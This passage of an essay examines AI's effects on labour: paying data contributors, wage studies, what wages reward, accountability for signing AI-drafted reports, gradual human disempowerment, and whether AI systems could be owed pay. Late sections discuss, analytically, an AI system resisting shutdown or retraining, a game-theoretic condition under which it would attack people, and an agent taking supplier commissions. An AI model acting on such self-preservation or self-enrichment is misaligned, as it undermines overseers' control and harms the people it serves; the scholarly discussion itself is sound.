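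None of the $2,000 goes to the accountants, textbook writers and contributors to online forums whose work the model learned from. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), the economists Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and Glen Weyl, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and colleagues argued that technology companies treat people's data as a free by-product and should instead pay for it as work. A developer can do without any one person's data, so one person has almost no power to demand payment. They therefore saw a need for union-like organisations to bargain for many people at once.

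Sometimes it's fairly clear whose work an AI learned from. Leigh describes an AI assistant for customer support that learned from millions of conversations, including the responses of the company's best workers. It raised productivity by 15% overall and by around 30% among less experienced and less skilled workers. In effect, the best workers had taught it to bring others closer to their own level. They were paid to talk to customers, but most of them probably didn't expect to train a tool as well when they agreed to their wages.

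Some people already earn money when AI companies license their work. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 per book, half of what an AI company would pay to use the book for three years, and authors could refuse. Licensing works when one organisation controls a large, identifiable collection that a developer wants. Someone who spent ten years answering tax questions on a forum would be paid only if the forum shared its licensing income.

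The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit over pirated books. Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, before legal fees. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In June 2025 the judge, William Alsup, had ruled that training a model on the books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that this didn't excuse building a library from pirate websites. He also found it lawful for Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them. Under his ruling, a developer could buy one second-hand copy for $10, train on it and owe the author nothing. The $3,000 per book therefore settled a piracy claim and is a poor guide to what a book is worth as training data.

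Another Californian judge found fair use that month but said that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, because large amounts of AI-written work could damage the market for the originals. If higher courts accept that argument, many more authors will be able to sell AI companies permission to train on their books.

One argument against paying everyone whose work trained a model is that the payments would be small. Suppose developers charge a $40 model fee per report and put $4 of it into a fund, customers produce 10 million reports a year, and the model learned from a billion documents. The fund would receive $40 million a year and pay four cents per document. Someone who had written 1,000 of them would get $40 a year, and finding that person and confirming what they wrote could easily cost more. The fund could grow if AI earns more, but it would still be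 split among an enormous number of claimants.

Another objection is that people have always learned from each other's work without paying for each use. The accountant doesn't owe royalties to the author of a textbook whenever a client pays a bill. Copyright protects the textbook's words but not its methods, and charging for methods would make learning more expensive for people as well. Compulsory licences could also favour the richest developers, who can afford them, and so weaken the competition that keeps the firm's model fee at $40. Much of the money might go to publishers and employers, because they often own the rights, and paying for work that already exists can't encourage anyone to produce it.

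These objections are strongest against tracing a payment to every contributor. The comparison with the accountant is less convincing, because a model might take work from all of a textbook's authors at once, which one human reader can't do. And although any one document is worth little, there would be no model without all of them together. Licences make sense for new work and for collections that developers still need, because developers have a reason to maintain the supply. For everyone else, a tax on AI profits that paid for public services would be cheaper to run than a billion tiny royalties, though people would benefit regardless of what they had written.

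### Whether the gains reach wages

Economists have started to measure how employers, workers and owners divide the gains. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, uses records from Anthropic's AI tools to compare occupations in which people use AI for at least half of the tasks with those in which they use it less. After 2023, real wages grew about 6.7 percentage points more slowly in the high-use occupations. Edlich and Slok put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. They found no significant effect on employment and suggest that firms are taking the gains by holding down pay.

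This would match the fixed-fee row in the table, but the evidence is thin. Only 321 of roughly 800 occupations were in the data, and Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) notes that just 11 counted as highly exposed. They included computer programmers, whose pay could have fallen because technology companies overhired during the pandemic. The results also don't rule out a large fall in employment. The central estimate was a fall of about 6%, nearly as large as the effect on wages, but the true figure could be anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth.

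The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) finds nearly the reverse. By June 2026, employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people of the same age in less exposed ones, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people. Base pay has so far diverged less than employment. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, which may explain why Edlich and Slok, who looked at all ages together, found no clear effect on jobs. It doesn't explain the disagreement about pay, because hiring fewer junior people, who earn the least, should raise the average wage in the occupation. Leigh adds that studies from Denmark and Australia find little evidence that AI is causing weak entry-level hiring.

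*AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026), a broader study using records that cover nearly all American employers, finds gains for workers but larger ones for owners. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to AI, roughly the difference between an average industry and one in the top sixth, raised output by 7%. Employment rose by 4% where AI probably needs a person to work with it, and didn't change significantly where it can work alone. Labour's share of income fell. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, shows how such a gain might be divided. In its example, an industry produces $100 of output and pays $60 of it in wages. If output grows by 10% and the wage bill by 4.8%, workers get $2.88 of the extra $10, or about 29%.

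Workers as a group are still better off in that example, although their share is smaller. But the effects Johnston and Makridis measure begin in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that exposure to AI may be correlated with other differences between occupations, such as pandemic over-hiring or how easily people can work from home. Both were changing quickly in 2021, so some of the effect may not be due to AI.

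The accountancy network PwC found that jobs asking for AI skills pay 62% more, Smith (2026) reports. The figure compares different jobs, so it doesn't mean that an accountant who learns to use an agent can expect a 62% rise. Many of the jobs asking for AI skills probably also require other rare skills.

Labour's share of output in American business outside farming fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to 凤凰网. The decline began decades ago, so AI did not start it. Gregory Daco, the chief economist of EY-Parthenon, says in Roytburg (2026), *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, that the economy's recent productivity gains predate AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu also sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly changed wages in any industry or group, though he expects that in the United States it may eventually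 lower pay more than it cuts jobs.

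## What people are paid for, and whether AI could be owed pay

Figures on wages and profits show who gets the money, but whether the split is fair depends on what a wage is for. An hourly worker at the accountancy firm used to earn $500 for spending ten hours on a report, and now earns $100 for spending two hours supervising the agent and signing the result. The client gets the same report and relies on the same signature.

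### What a wage is for

Philosophers mostly discuss pay as a question about desert, meaning what a person deserves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a claim about desert connects a person, the thing they deserve and the basis on which they deserve it, such as effort or contribution. The encyclopedia's ordinary examples, taken from Joel Feinberg's 1970 list, include an athlete who deserves a prize for excelling and an industrial accident victim who deserves compensation from a negligent employer. A wage could resemble the prize or the compensation.

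If a wage compensates people for a burden, two hours of work should earn less than ten, but $100 may be too little because the agent has taken over the easy hours. Ghosh and colleagues cite research on customer service in which automation took away the simple tasks that had given staff a rest, and the remaining work felt heavier. The worker's two hours of checking may likewise be more tiring than any two of the old ten, which would justify a higher hourly rate. The burden also includes the years of training the worker needed to recognise a wrongly listed van.

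Paying for effort rewards slowness. If one person checks a report in two hours and a colleague needs four hours for the same checks, the colleague would deserve twice as much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that effort usually counts only when its goal is worthwhile, but that doesn't solve the problem, because both people have the same goal.

The worker has a better claim if people deserve pay for what they contribute. If one draft in 50 contains an error that would cost the client $30,000, and the worker catches 80% of these errors, the checking is worth $480 per report to the client, nearly as much as the old wage.

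Contributions are hard to separate, though, when nobody produces the report alone. Without the worker's signature, the firm can't sell the report and loses $2,000. Without the firm's name and clients, the same $2,000 sale is lost. Without the agent, the firm has to pay $400 for eight more hours of work. These losses add up to $4,400, more than twice what the client pays, so the firm can't pay everyone the full amount that would be lost without them.

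The political philosopher John Rawls doubted that economic shares should depend at all on what people deserve. Samuel Scheffler defends this view by arguing that what someone deserves depends only on facts about that person, which suits criminal punishment, whereas a just share of income also depends on facts about other people. The worker's checking is equally careful whether three people in the city can do it or three thousand, but the going wage will be very different. Hurka (2014), in *Desert*, replies that what someone deserves can also depend on comparisons with other people.

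A simpler answer is that the firm owes whatever it agreed to pay. Someone who sells a desk for $400 has a right to the money whether or not they deserve it. Napoletano (2025), in *Desert or dignity?*, argues that wages are part of economic exchange and aren't the kind of thing people can deserve. On this view, the worker has no complaint about $100 if the agreement covers the current job. It probably doesn't, because the worker accepted $50 an hour to draft reports, and the job is now to check and sign five times as many. Agreement is also weak evidence of fairness if the worker's only alternative was unemployment.

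Napoletano thinks dignity explains unjust wages better than desert does. For example, if the firm pays a man $100 for supervising the agent and a woman $80 for the same work, she can object that it treats her as worth less, without first proving what either of them deserves.

A wage may also be what a person needs to live decently and have some social standing. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish decent work, which meets minimum conditions such as fair pay and job security, from meaningful work, which people value for more than the money. The worker's $100 may meet the minimum if there are enough reports to fill the hours the agent saves. If there aren't, it's hard to see why the accountancy firm, rather than the government, should supply the missing $400, since the worker would need it just as much if the firm had closed.

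The existing agreement settles what the firm owes this month, but it's a poor guide to what the next one should be. The worker's burden per hour has probably risen and their contribution has hardly fallen, so the new rate should be well above $50 an hour, even before counting the risk of signing.

### Being paid to take the blame

People in senior jobs often earn more partly because they are accountable for more. As AI agents do more of the work, a firm might end up paying someone mainly to be accountable for it.

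The risk can grow without anyone noticing. Suppose the worker earns $100,000 for 2,000 hours a year, and signed 200 reports a year before the agent but now signs 1,000. If one signed report in 500 still contains a serious error, and one serious error in ten leads to the signer losing their job, the worker's chance of losing the job within a year rises from about 4% to about 18%. If losing it costs $100,000 in income, the expected loss rises from about $4,000 to about $18,000 a year. The reports are no less accurate than before, and the worker's salary is the same.

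An extra $14 per report would cover the difference on average. Most people would want more, because they have only one career and can't spread the risk the way an insurer spreads its losses over thousands of customers.

Dangerous jobs often pay extra for similar reasons, and a well-informed person may reasonably accept one. But a firm can't shift guilt onto someone by paying them, so a partner who allows too little time for checking is still at fault. The arrangement also deceives the client, who takes the signature to mean that someone has checked the figures.

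So the job is fair only if it meets the conditions for fair blame, including the power to refuse. The firm should also tell applicants how many reports they would sign and how often past reports were wrong. It should pay the fines and legal costs of honest mistakes, and promise not to dismiss anyone over an error that the agreed checks could easily have missed. An employer that rejects these terms is probably looking for a scapegoat. If nobody could have caught the errors in time, the client needs the firm to be insured, and an employee's signature adds very little.

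### Credit for work that an agent did

The worker who signs a report may take the blame if it is bad but get little credit if it is good. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) treat achievement as the positive side of responsibility, since people deserve praise for good results on much the same grounds as blame for bad ones. They begin with Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, who lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later because even as the best human player he could no longer be at the top. Danaher and Nyholm fear that automation will open "achievement gaps" in ordinary jobs too and make work less meaningful.

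In their account, an achievement is greater when the result is valuable, when the person brought it about by more than luck, when it took effort, time or training, and when the person acted voluntarily. Winning the lottery, for example, isn't much of an achievement. Automation can leave people with less valuable tasks, reduce their effort, and weaken the connection between what they do and the result. The loss is greatest for people who follow automated instructions, such as warehouse workers whose routes an algorithm plans. Supervisors lose less because they still direct the work, but their connection to the result can also be weak, as with AlphaGo's designers, who didn't choose its winning moves.

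By these standards, a worker who finds the error about the leased vans in the agent's draft has achieved something, because it saves the client $30,000 and took skill that the worker spent years acquiring. If the worker signs without reading and the report happens to be right, that is closer to luck. More often, the worker will check carefully and find nothing wrong, which is harder to celebrate, but the client still has good reason to pay for it.

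Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that achievement gaps in some areas don't mean fewer achievements overall. An AI tool that detects skin cancer may make a specialist's skill less important, but it also helps less specialised doctors save patients they would otherwise have lost. Scripter calls this "achievement spread". In an "achievement swap", people spend the time they save on something else that is difficult and worthwhile. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had made this possible by taking over tedious calculations, which left more time for designing models.

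Scripter accepts that only evidence can show whether such gains outweigh the losses. At the accountancy firm, the answer depends on what the worker does with the eight hours. Spending them advising clients would be an achievement swap, but if the worker has to check four more reports, the job may become duller even though the firm produces more. Scripter thinks the warehouse workers mainly lose autonomy, because choosing a route was never much of an achievement.

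People have also long treated directing others as an achievement. Architects and conductors get much of the credit for buildings and performances, even though other people lay the bricks and play the notes. Danaher and Nyholm suggest giving more recognition to what teams achieve, though they doubt this would console someone whose part in the team had become marginal.

A person who directs an AI agent is like a conductor only if they make choices that shape the result, as a conductor does by setting the tempo and rehearsing the orchestra. A partner who just types "write the report" has arranged for the work to be done but has shaped little of it. A worker who chooses the method, rejects two drafts and rewrites the conclusions has a much better claim to the credit.

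*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the tasks more exposed to AI are the ones people enjoy. The researchers asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks on questions such as whether a task made them happy and whether they could decide how to do it. They then used GPT-4o to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. The tasks more exposed to AI scored higher on happiness, freedom and creativity, while the less exposed ones involved more emotional awareness, personal contact and relationships with other people.

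This is a reason to doubt the common hope that AI will take the drudgery and leave people the interesting work. But the study measured exposure with an index based on patents, so it shows which tasks AI might do or speed up, not which ones it has taken over. The differences may also be small, since the researchers counted any statistically significant gap of at least a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When they used only the human ratings, six of the seven differences remained, all except the one in creativity.

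Ranjit and colleagues suggest that workers write down their main ideas before the model drafts anything, and that employers give staff a say in which tasks are automated. At the accountancy firm, the worker could outline the report's argument before seeing the agent's version. This would take a few minutes, leave the worker with more of the credit, and make the agent's mistakes easier to notice.

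Some workers also expect AI to change how other people regard them. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed IT and healthcare workers, who expected AI to improve their hours but lower their standing, because others would wrongly assume it did most of their work. The restaurant and bar staff they interviewed expected no improvement in their hours but thought working with AI would raise their status. Each group had only eight people, so these are examples of what workers expect rather than a forecast.

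### When institutions no longer need workers

A wage also gives people influence. Staff who can stop work can make an employer listen, and a government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need human labour and thought to function. This need is easy to overlook because it has never gone away. People also influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.

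Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could remove the influence people have through their work and spending. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff or close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Most income then no longer goes to workers, so they have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what workers want. The companies that gain can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their jobs politically. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, and there may be no single moment when people can see that they have lost control.

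Workers could lose bargaining power even if every agent did exactly what its principal asked. Suppose the managing partner of an accounting firm has complete control of the firm's agent but would rather have people write the reports. If rivals use agents to undercut the firm, clients will leave, so the partner uses the agent after all, and every other firm does the same. Each partner still directs an agent, but accountants as a group can no longer get much by threatening to strike. Better oversight within each firm wouldn't solve this, because no agent has disobeyed.

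Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may live comfortably on investments or government payments while AI directs a growing share of the economy towards purposes that have little to do with them. In the absolute case, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Countries that live on oil are the nearest precedent for governments that would live on taxes from AI. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, argues that oil states neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax citizens' work, and that states living on AI taxes would do the same. The paper also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Norway was already a well-functioning democracy when it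 found oil, and it has remained one. That supports the paper's main recommendation, to pass the tax before governments lose their reason to care about their citizens.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's notes on the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that somebody will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they produce goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition among easily copied systems could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. Owners would also remain consumers, so companies and artists would still have to please people.

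The critic argues similarly about politics that presidents and heads of AI companies would keep their formal powers and are few enough to coordinate. If their AI systems were honest and did what they wanted, those systems could warn them before they lost control. The critic therefore expects power to end up with a few people, and guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is ten times more likely than everyone losing power to AI with the right ones. Because the process would be gradual, people might also have time to respond.

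*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* makes a different objection, that people don't have much control now. If most citizens of a democracy want a company to switch off a data centre, they can't reliably make that happen, because the law also protects the company. That is true, but politicians know that a majority can still vote out the government.

The objections about ownership and consumer demand apply much more strongly to owners than to everyone else. A worker who loses a $100,000 salary and owns no shares gets none of the income from AI and has little to spend. The worker can still vote, which could secure a share of that income through taxes or public ownership, but only if the government keeps respecting election results. The critic therefore has a good case that some people would keep control, but this is little comfort to people who live on their wages. They would do best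 to secure a share of ownership while employers still need them.

### Whether an AI system could have a claim to pay

So far, the $40 the firm pays for the agent's work on each report has gone to the developer. Someone might want to pay the agent itself for several reasons, and the agent would have to meet very different conditions for each one to apply.

Pay can be an incentive only if the agent wants money, or something money can buy, and lasts long enough to use it. In the experiment by Belotti and colleagues, promises of payment made no difference to how well models worked. An agent that keeps its memory for years might respond if good work earned it, for example, more computing time. But an agent that wanted money could also try to get it by taking commissions from suppliers. A firm that pays only to get better work has no reason to continue once it finds a cheaper method, so the agent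 isn't owed this kind of pay. The $100,000 that Andon Labs gave Luna was a budget for running the company's shop, not pay.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages could make people safer. They imagine an AI system whose goals conflict with people's. People may want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system may try to stop them, so each side has a reason to attack first. If the two sides could trade and rely on courts to enforce their agreements, each would have something to lose by attacking.

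A standard model of repeated games shows when this might work. Let *g* be what one side gains immediately by attacking, *t* what it gains from trade each year, and *w* the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. If an attack ends all future trade, peace is the better choice when

*t* × *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) > *g*.

If trade is worth 10 a year and *w* is 0.9, future trade is worth 90. An attack that gains 50 isn't worthwhile, but one that gains 200 is. The argument is therefore weakest for a system powerful enough to take everything at once, or one that would gain little from what people can offer. It hardly applies to the accountancy firm's agent, which the firm can stop using.

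Property rights for AI could also contribute to human disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* identifies them, along with wages, as a way people could lose their share of the economy, since an AI system that keeps its earnings can invest them. A high tax would slow this down, but it would also reduce the gains from trade that were supposed to keep the peace.

The limited personhood that Leibo and colleagues propose could include the right to make contracts, without anyone having to decide whether an AI system is conscious. But it would have to be clear which system had made a contract. If a developer runs a thousand copies of an agent and one of them signs a contract, the law would have to specify whether the other 999 share its debts and its bank account.

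The third reason for paying an AI system is that it might have interests of its own, so that things could go well or badly for it. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or will have the kind of goals and plans that matter morally. They don't claim that any system is conscious already.

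Asking an AI system whether it should be paid doesn't settle the question. In *Giving AI a voice*, an edited conversation, Fay and Flöther (2025) asked GPT-4o mini whether it expected compensation for its work. It replied that the question would become much more complex if AI systems were sentient, and produced a formula for calculating what an AI had contributed. Elsewhere, it called itself a tool without personal desires. A model trained on human writing can produce any of these answers whether or not it has interests, so the conversation is no evidence either way.

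The theories of what a wage is for give an AI system a weak claim to pay unless it has interests. Its contribution may be enormous, but so is a tractor's, and nobody thinks a farmer owes the tractor wages. The agent that drafts the accountancy firm's report hasn't agreed to any terms, and as far as anyone knows the work is no burden to it. It needs electricity and servers only in the sense that a tractor needs fuel.

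People can have duties towards something that isn't conscious. Leibo and colleagues discuss the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it. It doesn't claim that the river is conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a community might one day feel similarly about an AI system that had preserved its history and taught its children for generations. That would be a reason to look after the system, which isn't the same as paying it a wage.

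Even if an AI system had interests, money might not serve them. It doesn't need food or a home, and might benefit more from protection against deletion or from being able to refuse harmful work. Paying it wouldn't make up for forcing it to work, any more than a wage would justify forcing a person. Its consent would also be hard to trust, because a developer could train it to want to work for nothing. If an AI system ever had a claim to pay, the developer would be the first to owe it something, because the developer shapes what the system wants and collects the payment for its work.
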